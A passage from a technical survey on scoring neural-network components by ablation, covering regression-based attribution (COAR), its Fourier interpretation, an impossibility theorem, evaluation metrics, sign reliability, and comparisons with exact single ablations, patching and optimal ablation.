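Ablating A alone does nothing because B is still on. A has an effect of 2 when B is off, which happens with probability a, the ablation fraction, so A's coefficient is 2a. That is 0.2 at an ablation fraction of 10% and 1.5 at 75%. A's Shapley value is 1, half of the output the pair produces together.

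Regression at a low fraction therefore recovers only a small part of a redundant component's contribution. With k interchangeable components instead of two, each coefficient is 2aᵏ⁻¹. For three components at a fraction of 5%, each coefficient is 0.005, compared with a Shapley value of 2/3. A lasso penalty could easily set coefficients this small to zero.

In the next example, component E reverses the effect of component D:

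f = D(1 − 2E)

Turning D on lowers the output from 0 to −1 when E is on and raises it from 0 to 1 when E is off. The coefficient of D is therefore −(1 − a) + a = 2a − 1, which is −0.8 when a is 10% and +0.5 when a is 75%. Both values are correct, because at 10% E is usually on and D usually lowers the output, while at 75% E is usually off and D usually raises it. At 50%, D's coefficient is 0, even though turning D on or off always changes the output by 1.

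| Ablation fraction | A in the redundant pair | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (single-ablation effect) | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 10% | 0.2 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Average over all fractions (Shapley value) | 1 | 0 | −1 |

A score of zero can mean that a component has no effect, that another component can replace it, or that its effects cancel. Marichal and Mathonet give a formula for converting the coefficients at one fraction into those at another, but the formula requires the interactions, which a linear fit discards.

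### Trials of exactly equal size

Shah and colleagues specify trials of equal size in both their text and their pseudocode. If the released code does the same, the data determine only the differences between coefficients, not the overall level of the scores.

For example, suppose that three components add 3, 2 and 1 to the output, and that each trial ablates exactly one of them. The three outputs are then 3, 4 and 5. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 with a constant of 0 fit these outputs perfectly. So do scores of 1, 0 and −1 with a constant of 4, which give the third component a negative score even though it adds 1 to the output. Running the intact network would rule out the second set, which predicts an output of 4 instead of the actual 6, but no trial leaves the network intact.

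Differences between scores still have a clear meaning. For any two components i and j, wᵢ − wⱼ is the average output with i on and j off, minus the average output with j on and i off. This compares two ablations of the same size. Fixing the zero point requires knowing how the average output changes when more or fewer components are on, which trials of a single size cannot show.

The penalty or the solver therefore sets the zero point. A ridge penalty, which penalises squared coefficients, gives the set of scores whose mean is zero. A lasso penalty, which penalises absolute values, gives a set whose median is zero. In the example above, lasso gives 1, 0 and −1, whose absolute values sum to 2, rather than 3, 2 and 1, whose absolute values sum to 6.

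The usage example for MadryLab's *fast_l1*, the lasso solver behind COAR, starts with all weights at zero and lowers the penalty in 100 steps to a millionth of its starting value. If the trials have equal sizes and the solver leaves the constant unpenalised, at most half of an example's coefficients can be positive and at most half negative, regardless of the network. A positive coefficient would then mean that a component raises the output by more than the median component. Anyone with the published scores could check whether the signs stay within these limits.

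How much this matters depends on the distribution of effects. Suppose that ablating 231 of 2,306 filters lowers the margin by 4 on average, or about 0.017 per filter. With a ridge penalty, a filter that does nothing would get a score of about −0.017. With a lasso penalty, the shift is the median effect, so the lasso is the safer choice here only if most filters do almost nothing. In that case, the median is close to zero and most of the signs are right.

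The problem disappears if the code instead turns off each filter independently with probability 10%, because the number of ablated filters would then range from about 200 to 260 in most trials, which is enough variation to determine the zero point. When all the test ablations turn off the same number of filters, the correlation between predicted and actual outputs doesn't depend on the zero point, so a high correlation on such a test is not evidence that the signs of small scores are right.

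### The linear fit as part of a Fourier expansion

*Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) studies the same regression for datamodels, where the switches include or exclude training examples. The proof does not depend on what the switches control, so it also applies to components, provided the switches are independent.

They first rescale each switch to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

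φᵢ = (xᵢ − (1 − a)) / √(a(1 − a))

For a set S of components, φ_S is the product of the rescaled switches for the components in S. Any output function of N switches is a weighted sum of these 2ᴺ products, much as a sound wave is a weighted sum of pure tones, and the weights are called its Fourier coefficients. The empty set's coefficient equals the average output, N coefficients belong to single components, and the rest belong to sets of two or more. The products are uncorrelated, so the variance of the output is the sum of the squared coefficients, excluding the empty set's.

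The least-squares fit keeps the average and the N single-component terms. Each regression coefficient wᵢ is the Fourier coefficient of component i divided by √(a(1 − a)). Saunshi and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the best linear fit is the sum of the squared Fourier coefficients for all sets of two or more components. The error therefore measures only interaction between components, at least when the switches fully determine the network's output.

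In the redundant pair at an ablation fraction of 10%, each single-component term contributes 0.0036 to the variance and the pair term 0.0324, so the linear fit explains only 18% of the variance. At an ablation fraction of 75%, it explains 86%. The same network can therefore look mostly interactive or mostly additive, depending on the ablation fraction.

The sign-reversal example is more worrying. When 10% of components are ablated, the linear fit explains 92% of the variance, a correlation of 0.96 between predicted and actual outputs. But D's coefficient is −0.8 at 10% and +0.5 at 75%, so an excellent fit at one fraction doesn't guarantee that a coefficient will keep its sign at another. The pair term is small at 10% because E is seldom ablated, not because the interaction is weak.

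Why should a linear fit work at all on a deep network? Saunshi and colleagues offer an explanation based on noise stability. Take a random state of the switches, and make a second state by keeping each switch with probability ρ and redrawing it otherwise. Let h be the average product of the two outputs, divided by the average squared output. They show that

(sum of squared weights for sets of two or more) / (sum of all squared weights) ≤ (1 − h) / (1 − ρ²)

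If the output hardly changes when many switches change, the noise stability h is close to 1, and interactions between switches can have only a small effect on the output. In experiments with networks trained on random subsets of the data, about 44% of 1,000 test examples had a noise stability above 0.9. The linear fit was good for examples the networks got confidently right or wrong, and worse for those near the boundary between answers.

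The bound is less informative than it looks, because the sum of all squared weights includes the squared average output. If a margin averages 10 and has a standard deviation of 1, the constant term accounts for 99% of the total. Even if interactions produced all of the variation, the ratio would be only 1%. The relevant measure for component scores is the share of the variation they explain, and noise stability at a small ρ gives little information about it.

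One can also estimate the total interaction from pairs of overlapping states, without fitting any coefficients. The number of runs this needs does not grow with the number of switches, so even for a network with tens of thousands of components, the estimate could show in advance whether a linear fit is worth the computation.

Interactions also make the coefficients noisier. With m trials, the standard error of a coefficient is roughly the standard deviation of the residuals divided by √(m·a(1 − a)). With 50,000 trials, a = 10%, and a residual standard deviation of 1, the standard error is about 0.015, nearly as large as the average effect of 0.017 in the earlier example. The signs of many small coefficients could then be due to chance, even with a perfectly chosen zero point.

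A lasso penalty worsens this at low ablation fractions. Saunshi and colleagues derive a formula which implies that a penalty of λ moves each coefficient towards zero by λ/(2a(1 − a)), so the same penalty shrinks them almost twice as much at 5% ablation as at 10%.

One way to handle interaction is to use a nonlinear model. In their work on training tasks, Zhang, Duan and Zhang fitted a kernel model, which predicts the output for one subset from the outputs for similar subsets. It reduced the residual error from 4.4 to 1.0 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.2 to 0.1 in a reinforcement learning problem where the linear model already fitted well. However, a kernel model doesn't give each switch a single score, as a linear model does.

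### An impossibility theorem for attribution

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular methods for scoring input features can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the model's output on the example minus its average output over a baseline, such as a black image. When the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which applies Shapley values to input features, meet both conditions.

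Suppose a user has only the scores and wants to know whether the output rises or falls as one feature increases slightly. The user's rule for deciding has some probability of being right for models where the output rises, and some probability for models where it falls. By the theorem, these two probabilities, each taken for the least favourable model, add up to at most 1. A coin flip reaches this limit, with ½ for each. The result also holds for any other pair of behaviours near the example.

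The proof constructs models that behave in any chosen way near the example and still receive any chosen score. This is possible because a complete method has to account for the whole difference between the example and the baseline. Changing the model far from the example can therefore raise or lower a feature's score without changing what happens nearby. Two conditions make room for the construction:

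- The feature can vary over an interval around its actual value, and the baseline has some probability of falling outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine the chosen behaviour near the example with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures that were not worst cases, which matters because a worst-case theorem could be harmless in practice. For simple models of the form cxⁿ − x, with c drawn from a normal distribution, they show that the sign of a complete and linear score differs from the sign of the local slope at least a quarter of the time. In experiments on eight datasets, SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the effects of small changes to a feature about as well as random guessing.

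The theorem does not apply to regression scores, for two reasons. First, regression coefficients are not complete. In the redundant pair, they add up to 0.4 at an ablation fraction of 10% and to 3 at 75%, whereas the output rises by 2. Second, a component's switch has only two settings. Bilodeau and colleagues say that their proof extends to discrete features with more than a few values, but an on/off switch has no region between the example and the baseline where a change could go undetected.

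Neuron Shapley values are complete when they come from full orderings, so the theorem excludes them only because of the number of settings, and a similar failure is easy to construct. For example, two networks might each have two components and output 0 with both off and 2 with both on. With one component on, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 3. Every component then has a Shapley value of 1, but ablating one component lowers the first network's output by 1 and raises the second's by 1. Regression at 10% ablation gives different coefficients for the two networks, 1 and −0.6, because it gives most weight to states close to the intact network. Regression can also give misleading coefficients, but only when the interaction is much stronger. A component with a single-ablation effect of −1 would get a coefficient of 1 only if it raised the output by 19 whenever the other component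 was off.

The theorem applies more directly to integrated gradients and conductance computed over a layer's activations, because activations are continuous and the scores in a layer add up to a difference in output. If we treat the activations as the input to the rest of the network, a positive score does not guarantee that slightly increasing the activation would raise the output. The theorem does not show that the scores are wrong about full ablation, which moves the activation all the way to the baseline.

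Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to their learned scores because adding a constant to all of them changes nothing, so they need not add up to any particular total. They also point out that the method optimises the task of interest directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. The first argument seems right, but it also means that the scores have no meaningful zero and their signs carry no information.

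Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that a user should define the question precisely and then query the model repeatedly. For components, that means running the relevant ablation when there are few enough candidates to make this feasible.

### Assumptions behind a score

The equality between a regression coefficient and an average effect requires only independent switches and enough trials. Using the score to predict what a particular ablation will do requires more:

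- Additivity: the effect of a component is about the same whatever else is off. Without it, the coefficient is still a correct average, but adding up the coefficients of ten components need not give the effect of ablating all ten.
- A fixed ablation: the replacement value is the same in the trials and in the intervention that the score is supposed to predict. Resampling makes the output random even when the switches are fixed, so the regression then estimates an average over replacement values as well, and more of the scatter is noise.
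- A fixed ablation fraction: the new ablation turns off about the same share of the network as the trials did. A score from trials with 10% of the filters off describes networks with about 10% missing, and a researcher who plans to ablate three filters is asking about a different state.
- A fixed output function: the score describes one number, and the choice of number can itself create interactions. Suppose the logit of "cat" is 5, component A raises the logit of "dog" from 1 to 3, and component B raises that of "fox" from 1 to 3. Each logit is a plain sum. But the correct-class margin subtracts only the highest wrong logit, so it equals 4 − 2 max(A, B), and the two components behave as a redundant pair. Ablating either one leaves the margin at 2, while ablating both raises it to 4. With the difference between the "cat" and "dog" logits as the output function, A would score −2 at every fraction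 and B would score 0.

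## Experiments that predict the effect of unseen random ablations

Component scores are predictions about ablations, so researchers can test them on ablations not used to compute them. Shah and colleagues introduced such a test with COAR in 2024. For each example, they fit the scores on one collection of random ablations and then draw a second collection. They use the scores to predict the output under each new ablation, run the ablated network to get the true output, and compute the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true outputs. The correlation is 1 if plotting the true outputs against the predictions gives points exactly on a rising line, and near 0 if the predictions are useless. They report the average correlation over examples.

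### COAR on image classifiers and small language models

The three main models were the ResNet-18 (2,306 filters, or 2,344 in an appendix), the ResNet-50 (22,720 filters) and the vision transformer (82,944 weight rows). On the ResNet-50, with 5% of the filters ablated in each test, COAR's predictions had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true margins. Single-ablation effects, the best of the four baselines, averaged 0.34. After an ideal rescaling, COAR's predictions would explain roughly 42% of the variance in the margins (the square of the correlation), and single-ablation effects roughly 12%. Neuron conductance and internal influence had low correlations on all three models.

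The low figure for single ablation is evidence that filters interact strongly. Zeroing weights involves no randomness, so each single-ablation effect is exact apart from rounding. If the effects were additive, their sums would predict every joint ablation perfectly. A filter's effect in the intact ResNet-50 must therefore be a poor predictor of its effect when 1,135 other filters are off. COAR's coefficients do better because they are averages over such states.

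On the ResNet-18, Shah and colleagues fitted the scores using ablations of 10% of the filters and got a correlation of 0.74 on new ablations of the same size. The correlation fell to 0.70 when they ablated 12.5% of the filters and to 0.68 at 15%. This decline is small, but the tests cover only a narrow range, from 231 to about 346 ablated filters.

A network with a single fully connected layer, trained on CIFAR-10, gave a higher correlation of 0.85. If that means one hidden layer, each logit is a sum over neurons. The remaining error must then come from changes in which wrong class has the highest logit, or from noise in the coefficients.

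For GPT-2, they used 1,000 short stories and averaged the margin over all the tokens in a story. The correlation was 0.83 when the tests removed 5% of the components, 0.85 at 2.5% (the fraction used for fitting) and 0.89 at 1%. For Phi-2, they used 500 yes-or-no questions about a passage of text. The correlations at the same three fractions were 0.58, 0.66 and 0.66. Averaging over many tokens probably makes GPT-2's output easier to predict, because interactions that matter for only one token partly cancel. Phi-2 also had half as many trials for nearly as many components. Neither result has a single-ablation baseline, so COAR's advantage over single ablation remains untested on these two models.

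### Training fraction, number of trials and halved activations

Shah and colleagues chose ablation fractions that left the networks working. Removing 15% of the components sharply lowered the accuracy of the ResNets but not that of the vision transformer. They also fitted two sets of scores for the ResNet-50, one with 5% of the components ablated and one with 10%. The 5% scores better predicted the effects of small ablations, and the 10% scores those of large ones, as one would expect if each coefficient averages a component's effect over the ablated networks used to fit it.

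Cutting the trials to a fifth lowered the correlation on the ResNet-18 only from about 0.70 to 0.65. On the ResNet-50, COAR still beat single ablation with a fifth of the trials. That is 20,000 runs per image, compared with 22,721 for single ablation, so COAR's advantage doesn't depend on extra computation. Although 20,000 trials are too few to determine every score, the predictions were still useful because predicting the combined effect of ablating 1,136 filters doesn't require an accurate score for each one.

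They also tried halving the activations of the ablated components instead of setting them to zero. On the ResNet-18, this gave a correlation above 0.75 for most ablation fractions between 1% and 40%. Halving disturbs the network less, so the effects are more nearly additive. The resulting coefficients had a high cosine similarity with those from zeroing, and they also predicted the outcomes of zeroing. But cosine similarity and correlation both ignore overall size. If the output changes in proportion to the activation, coefficients from halving would predict only half the effect of zeroing.

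Experiments are needed to show whether half an ablation has half the effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats partial ablation as a dose and measures how later components respond. In one case, a straight line fitted to a neuron's contribution at three doses predicted its contribution at other doses. This somewhat supports scaling up from partial ablations, though one neuron's response is much simpler than the output of a network with hundreds of filters turned off.

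### Attention heads in ten vision-language models

The 2024 experiments used models that were small even then. In *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models* (2025), Kim, Kang and colleagues applied the same regression to ten vision-language models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, from the LLaVA, InternVL and Qwen families. These models turn an image into a series of tokens and process them together with the text. Kim and colleagues had the models name the main object in a photograph to find out which attention heads carry information from the image tokens to the text tokens.

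Their ablation blocks only that transfer. For each ablated head, they replace the keys and values at the image tokens with averages over 100 other images. These keys and values determine what the head can collect from the image. The head can still move information between text tokens. The output function is the logit of the correct answer minus the average logit over the vocabulary, rescaled so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with every head blocked scores 0.

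For each of 200 images, they ran 10,000 trials with a random 75% of the heads blocked. They fitted an elastic net to 80% of the trials and tested it on the rest. The average explained variance, R², ranged from 0.77 for InternVL2.5-8B to 0.92 for InternVL2.5-1B, with correlations from 0.88 to 0.96. These fits are better than those for the ResNets, even though most of the heads were blocked. These models have far fewer components than the ResNets, with about a thousand heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and the ablation removes only part of each head's function. Scoring one image on LLaVA-1.5-7B took 0.81 GPU hours.

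In 80% of cases, ablating heads one at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B revealed no head that accounted for more than 5% of the output. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because many heads contribute to the output and because other heads may compensate when one is blocked. Small effects from single ablation alone cannot distinguish between these explanations. If 50 heads each contribute 2% and the contributions add up, single ablation measures their small effects correctly, but if heads can replace one another, it underestimates their effects far more than trials with 75% of the heads blocked do.

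Kim and colleagues test the ranking in two more ways. They start with all heads blocked and restore them in order, from the highest coefficient down. Faithfulness is the output with only the restored heads working, and they count how many heads it takes to raise it above 0.8. To measure completeness, they block those heads instead, leave the others working, and count how many it takes to bring the output below 0.2. On both tests, they needed fewer heads with the regression ranking than with a random order or a ranking by attention to the image or by single-ablation effect.

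The faithfulness check somewhat favours the regression because it tests networks with most heads blocked, like those the regression was fitted to. Completeness is a fairer comparison because it starts from the full model. Completeness also required many more heads than faithfulness, and the gap grew with model size. A small group of heads can therefore produce most of the output on its own, while the remaining heads can produce much of it without that group. Redundancy would produce this pattern, which supports the explanation that heads compensate for one another.

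Kim and colleagues also varied the share of heads blocked in the trials from 12.5% to 87.5%. Rankings from trials with more than half the heads blocked did better on both checks. The coefficients were also stable when the question was reworded, with nine rewordings giving coefficients that had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 to the originals. However, that similarity depends mostly on the large coefficients, and the faithfulness check selects heads from the top of the ranking, so neither result shows that the negative coefficients are right.

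### Adding interaction terms

A linear fit can fail because it has too few trials or because the effects aren't additive. More trials help only with the first problem. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared a lasso with a model that includes interactions, mainly on inputs with some words, sentences or image patches hidden. With more trials, the lasso's R² on new trials levelled off while the interaction model's kept rising. This suggests that the lasso's remaining error came largely from interactions.

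They then applied the method to attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, three layers at a time, with accuracy on history questions as the output. They fitted many small decision trees to the results of random ablations and converted the trees into a Fourier expansion with terms for single heads and for groups. Groups accounted for a larger share of the variation in deeper layers, especially groups of heads in the same layer. For heads, they compared the two methods by accuracy after pruning. The interaction model did better, but this comparison doesn't measure how much the group terms improve predictions for new random ablations.

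Interactions are not always worth modelling. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, fits a simple additive model first and adds pair terms only if that model makes systematic errors on new interventions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, an additive model predicted changes in refusal behaviour with an R² of 0.983, and pair terms did not detectably improve its predictions. Predictions for GPT-2 small on the names task did require pair terms. Of the three pairings of head groups tested, the one between name mover heads and negative name mover heads improved prediction most.

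In November 2026, Laatu, Bal and colleagues extended the idea to groups of three in *Higher Order Component Attribution via Learned Surrogates in High Energy Physics*. Their models classify jets, the narrow sprays of particles from collisions in an accelerator. A jet can have one, two or three prongs, depending on the particle it came from. Laatu and colleagues use the term component attribution, but they perturb the measured properties of the input particles, not parts of the network.

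For each jet, they make 50,000 small random changes to the particles and train a smaller surrogate network to predict how the classifier's output responds. The surrogate is a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, built from smooth curves that are easy to differentiate. Its second derivative with respect to two particles measures how much the effect of one depends on the other, and a third derivative does the same for three particles. They compare these interactions with energy correlators, standard quantities in physics that weight each pair or triplet of particles by momentum and angular separation.

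For jets with two prongs, pair interactions in the Particle Transformer classifier had a rank correlation of about 0.3 with the contributions to the energy correlator. In a transformer with ordinary attention, the correlation was about 0. The difference may arise because the Particle Transformer receives information about pairs of particles directly. Its triplet interactions had a weaker but positive correlation. The interaction terms therefore added a modest link between the classifier's behaviour and known physics.

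It is unclear whether the interactions also improved prediction, because the surrogate was not compared with a linear model, which may also do well when the perturbations are small. On 10,000 new perturbations per jet, the full surrogate's median R² was at least 0.99 for the eight-block Particle Transformer and between 0.85 and 0.88 for the ordinary transformer of the same depth. The ordinary transformer's interactions match physics less closely, but this could partly be because its surrogate is less accurate. Both the match and the surrogate's accuracy decline as the ordinary transformer's number of blocks increases.

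### What correlation and random sets leave untested

Correlation ignores errors of scale and offset. If the true margins after three ablations are 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the last prediction is off by 3. R² does count such errors:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the true outputs from their average)

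In this example, R² is 1 − 14/2 = −6, which means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average. Kim and colleagues report both R² and correlation, while Shah and colleagues compare methods by correlation alone. Correlation suits the baselines, which have no fitted constant, but it doesn't show whether a score of 0.1 corresponds to a change of 0.1 in the margin.

Erramilli gives an example of how large a pure scale error can be. In a small transformer trained on artificial sequences, gradient estimates predicted the effects of large joint interventions with an average R² of 0.818. The estimates were too large because the output levelled off as the interventions grew. Multiplying them all by one fitted number raised R² to 0.960 without changing the correlation. Fitting that number to just sixteen measured interventions was enough to reach 0.955.

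The correlation can also be high even if many coefficients have the wrong sign. The test adds up hundreds or thousands of coefficients at a time, and the large ones dominate the sum. Suppose that COAR's coefficients for the ResNet-50 follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The half closest to zero then accounts for about 7% of the sum of squares. Reversing the sign of every coefficient in that half would lower the expected correlation from 0.65 to about 0.56, still well above the 0.34 for single ablation.

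Random sets also seldom resemble the sets that people want to ablate. At an ablation fraction of 5%, three particular filters are all off in about one trial in 8,000, or 12 or 13 of COAR's 100,000 trials, and about 1,133 other filters are off with them. A strong interaction among the three would hardly affect the correlation, but it could determine the effect of ablating only those three. COAR's own edits ablate small, deliberately chosen sets, so they need a separate test.

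Some later work directly measures the effect of removing chosen sets. *SPEX* (2025), the predecessor of *ProxySPEX*, reports R² over 10,000 random trials and also how much the output changes when the most influential parts of the input are removed. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) fits a regression to random ablations of attention heads but also runs all 31 possible ablations of each selected group of five. This is only practical for small groups, since ten heads would need 1,023 runs, but it avoids having to extrapolate to untested combinations within the group, at least when nothing else in the network is ablated.

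### Standard errors and individual signs

The published figures for the ResNet-50 allow a rough estimate of how precise each coefficient is. The estimate is not one that Shah and colleagues make, and it assumes plain least squares instead of their penalised solver. Let N be the number of components, m the number of trials and a the ablation fraction, and let S be the share of the output's variance that the best linear fit would explain. With the output's standard deviation as the unit,

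typical coefficient ≈ √(S / (N·a(1 − a)))

standard error ≈ √((1 − S) / ((m − N)·a(1 − a)))

The size of a typical coefficient here is the root-mean-square deviation of the coefficients from their average. The standard error uses m − N where the simpler formula uses m, because fitting 22,720 coefficients uses up a substantial part of the information in 100,000 trials.

S has to come from the correlation. Squaring 0.65 gives 0.42, but noise in the coefficients lowers the correlation, so S must be higher. Under the same assumptions,

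correlation² ≈ S² / (S + (1 − S)·N/(m − N))

which gives S ≈ 0.53. The typical coefficient is then about 0.022 and the standard error about 0.011, a ratio of about two. (Without the correction for noise, the ratio would be 1.6.) The other 47% of the variance would be due to interactions.

If the true coefficients follow a normal distribution centred on zero, a ratio of two means that about 15% of the estimates have the wrong sign. Only a little over a third lie more than two standard errors from zero. The same calculation for other models gives:

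| Model | Coefficients | Trials used for fitting | Correlation | Typical coefficient / standard error | Estimated share of wrong signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 | 50,000 | 0.74 | 5.2 | 6% |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 | 100,000 | 0.65 | 2.0 | 15% |
| GPT-2 | 64,512 | 200,000 | 0.85 | 3.0 | 10% |
| Phi-2 | 55,552 | 100,000 | 0.66 | 1.3 | 21% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 1,024 | 8,000 | 0.91 | 6.2 | 5% |

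Phi-2 and the ResNet-50 have almost the same correlation, but the signs for Phi-2 are less reliable because it has fewer than two trials per coefficient.

The true share of wrong signs could be higher or lower than this estimate. Many networks probably have a few components with large effects and a great many with almost none. The root mean square then mostly reflects the few, and a coefficient picked at random is likely to be smaller than its standard error, which makes a wrong sign more likely. A lasso penalty lowers the share because it sets many doubtful coefficients to zero, leaving them without a sign. The estimate also leaves out any error in the zero point, which could reverse the signs of more small coefficients.

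For the ResNet-50, a coefficient several times larger than 0.011 in magnitude probably has the right sign as an average effect, but the sign of a coefficient near or below 0.011 is unreliable. Averaging over images may help less than expected, because the images share the same ablated copies of the network, and a copy that performs badly on all of them shifts all their coefficients together.

A researcher who cares about the sign of one filter's effect can measure it with far fewer runs. They can draw a random set of other filters to ablate, run the network with the filter on and then off, and repeat with new sets. Everything else is the same within each pair of runs, so most of the noise cancels. If interactions are mainly between pairs of filters, about seven pairs of runs, or 14 runs in total, would match the precision that the regression reaches with 100,000. Doing this for all 22,720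 filters would take about 318,000 runs, so it is better to rank the filters by regression first and then use paired runs to check the few that matter.

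## Comparisons with components ablated one at a time

Ablating each component on its own and comparing the exact effects with the scores from a method that needs less compute tests those scores more directly than random joint ablations, which test only sums of many scores. It takes one run per component for every example, so it is mostly limited to small networks and to large components such as attention heads.

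The scores can agree with the exact effects on which components have the largest effects, on the order of all the components, or on the sizes of the effects. Suppose five components have exact effects of 4, 3, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and a method that needs less compute scores them 8, 6, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The method identifies the top two but reverses the other three, which lowers the Spearman correlation (the correlation between the two sets of ranks) to 0.6. Its scores for the top two, the only components that matter, are twice the exact effects, so it could be used to shortlist components but not to predict an effect.

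### Connections in a model of the fly's visual system

In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) ran such a comparison on flyvis, a network wired according to the map of neurons and connections in the fruit fly's visual system. Its 1.5 million connections fall into 604 classes, one for each pair of connected cell types, and each class has a single strength that Dhawan could set to zero. Flyvis comes in 50 trained versions that estimate motion from video, and Dhawan used the ten that performed best according to a figure stored with the release.

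The study's two output functions are the model's output for motion in the true direction of a moving striped pattern, and its output for backward motion when the stripes swap black and white at every step. Dhawan ran every ablation three times because GPU arithmetic is not perfectly repeatable. The repeats always had the same top 20 connections, and their rank correlations were at least 0.98, so noise cannot explain a large disagreement with the scores that take less compute.

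Dhawan's main replacement value for a connection is its average current over six other movies. Averaging over the test movie itself leaked information, because these averages differ from movie to movie. The scores that need little compute came from two versions of attribution patching. One estimates the effect of zeroing a connection, and the other the effect of replacing its current with the average.

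Averaged over models and behaviours, the zero-ablation version had a Spearman correlation of only 0.126 with the exact effects of mean replacement, compared with 0.872 for the mean-replacement version. The zero-ablation scores did estimate the effects of zeroing well, correlating at 0.89 with the exact values. The difference is probably due in large part to connections that carry a nearly constant, nonzero value, since zeroing such a connection can have a large effect even when replacing it with its mean has almost none.

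Both versions still found most of the important connections. Dhawan measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random member of the true top 20 scores higher than a random connection from the other 584. The zero-ablation version scored 0.933 and the mean-replacement version 0.970. These figures overstate the accuracy because the top group is so small. At 0.933, an average top-20 connection still has about 39 lesser connections ranked above it, and at 0.970 it has about 18. The top 20 connections picked by the two versions included about 10 and 13 of the true top 20, respectively, while random guessing would find fewer than one.

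This makes the scores useful for screening. The true top 20s for the ten models and two behaviours contain 400 entries in total, and 72 of these were missing from the top 40s produced by the mean-replacement version. Exact ablation of only the 40 highest-scoring connections in each case would therefore recover 82% of the important ones with about a fifteenth of the runs.

The wrong replacement also gives a poor ordering of the connections that matter most. When Dhawan restricted the comparison to the 100 connections with the largest effects, the correlation was 0.132 for the zero-ablation version and 0.783 for the other. Integrated gradients, with 20 points along a path from the average currents to the actual ones, reached only about 0.48 on the full set of 604 connections. Its path changes all the connections together, so its scores need not match the effects of changing one at a time.

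The rankings also depend on the replacement value. On average, the top-20 lists under zero, mean and counterfactual replacement have only 6.6 connections in common for forward motion and 5.3 for backward motion. Dhawan concludes that effect sizes are meaningful only for the intervention used to measure them. That seems right, though rank correlations cannot test sizes directly. The sizes for backward motion are also unreliable because Dhawan divides every effect by the intact output, which is as low as 0.015 in one model, so tiny changes look large. This division does not change the ranks within a model.

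### Patching and zero ablation

Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, gives an exact version of this difference for a simplified network in which components add their outputs independently. Let c_A be what a component adds to the output on sentence A, and c_B what it adds on sentence B. Then, in a run on sentence B,

patching in the activation from A changes the output by c_A − c_B

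zero ablation changes the output by −c_B

Patching measures the contrast between two inputs, while zero ablation measures the component's absolute level on one of them, so the size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. If a component adds 5 on sentence A and 4.5 on sentence B, patching its value from A into B raises the output by 0.5, and ablating it on B lowers the output by 4.5. If it adds 1 on A and −1 on B, patching raises the output by 2 and ablation raises it by 1.

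Khemais then measured both in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on five pairs of sentences from the names task. For each pair, a greedy search chose six attention heads or MLP blocks so that patching their activations from one sentence into the other would restore as much of the answer as possible. On a scale where 1 is full recovery, patching reached at least 0.96 for four pairs and 0.67 for the fifth. The effect of zeroing the same six sites in the first sentence differed from the effect of patching by 0.224 to 0.852.

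The gap is large, but its cause is uncertain. These effects come from intervening on six sites at once, so they include interactions among the sites. Patching also restores activations in the second sentence, whereas ablation removes them from the first, and that alone can make the results differ for redundant components. A cleaner test would patch and zero one site at a time in the same run.

### Optimal ablation as a choice of replacement value

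If the replacement value matters this much, a researcher needs some principle for choosing it. Li and Janson's proposal, optimal ablation, uses the constant a that minimises

the average over inputs x of loss(network on x with the component set to a)

Replacing a component's output with the constant that does the least average damage does no more average damage than zero or mean ablation, since both also insert constants. It also does no more than resampling, whose damage is an average over many constants and so can't be lower than the damage from the best one. The comparison doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, because its replacement depends on the input x.

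Suppose a component's activation is −2 on half the inputs and +2 on the other half, and the next step turns negative numbers into zero. The intact output is then 0 or 2. Mean ablation makes the output 0 on every input, so the squared error is 0 on half the inputs and 4 on the other half, an average of 2. Resampling also gives an average error of 2. Setting the activation to 1 gives an output of 1 and an error of 1 on every input. By Li and Janson's reasoning, the lost information accounts for an error of 1, and the other half of the error from mean ablation comes from a badly chosen value.

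The proposal assumes that the best constant makes the rest of the network behave as if it only lacked the information. That holds here, because 1 is the best guess for an output that is equally often 0 and 2. A deep network may have no such constant, in which case even the smallest achievable damage would include some spoofing. The best constant also depends on the loss and the set of inputs. Because it is best on average, it can be a poor choice for the single example that a component score is supposed to explain, and it may no longer be the best once other components are off. The result in the fly model also suggests that gradient scores built for mean replacement would need to be rebuilt for these constants.

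### Saturation and cancellation

Even with matching replacement values, a first-order estimate can miss an important component. In *AtP*, researchers at Google DeepMind traced most of the misses to two causes. They wanted a first pass that takes little compute on very large models. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

The first cause is saturation. A head turns its attention scores into weights with the softmax function, which is nearly flat when one position already has almost all the weight. Suppose a head chooses between two positions and the first position's score is 6 higher, so its weight is 0.998. Patching the head's query (the vector that determines what it looks for) makes the two scores equal, so the weight falls to 0.5. The slope at the starting point is 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the change is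 −0.015, while the true change is −0.498.

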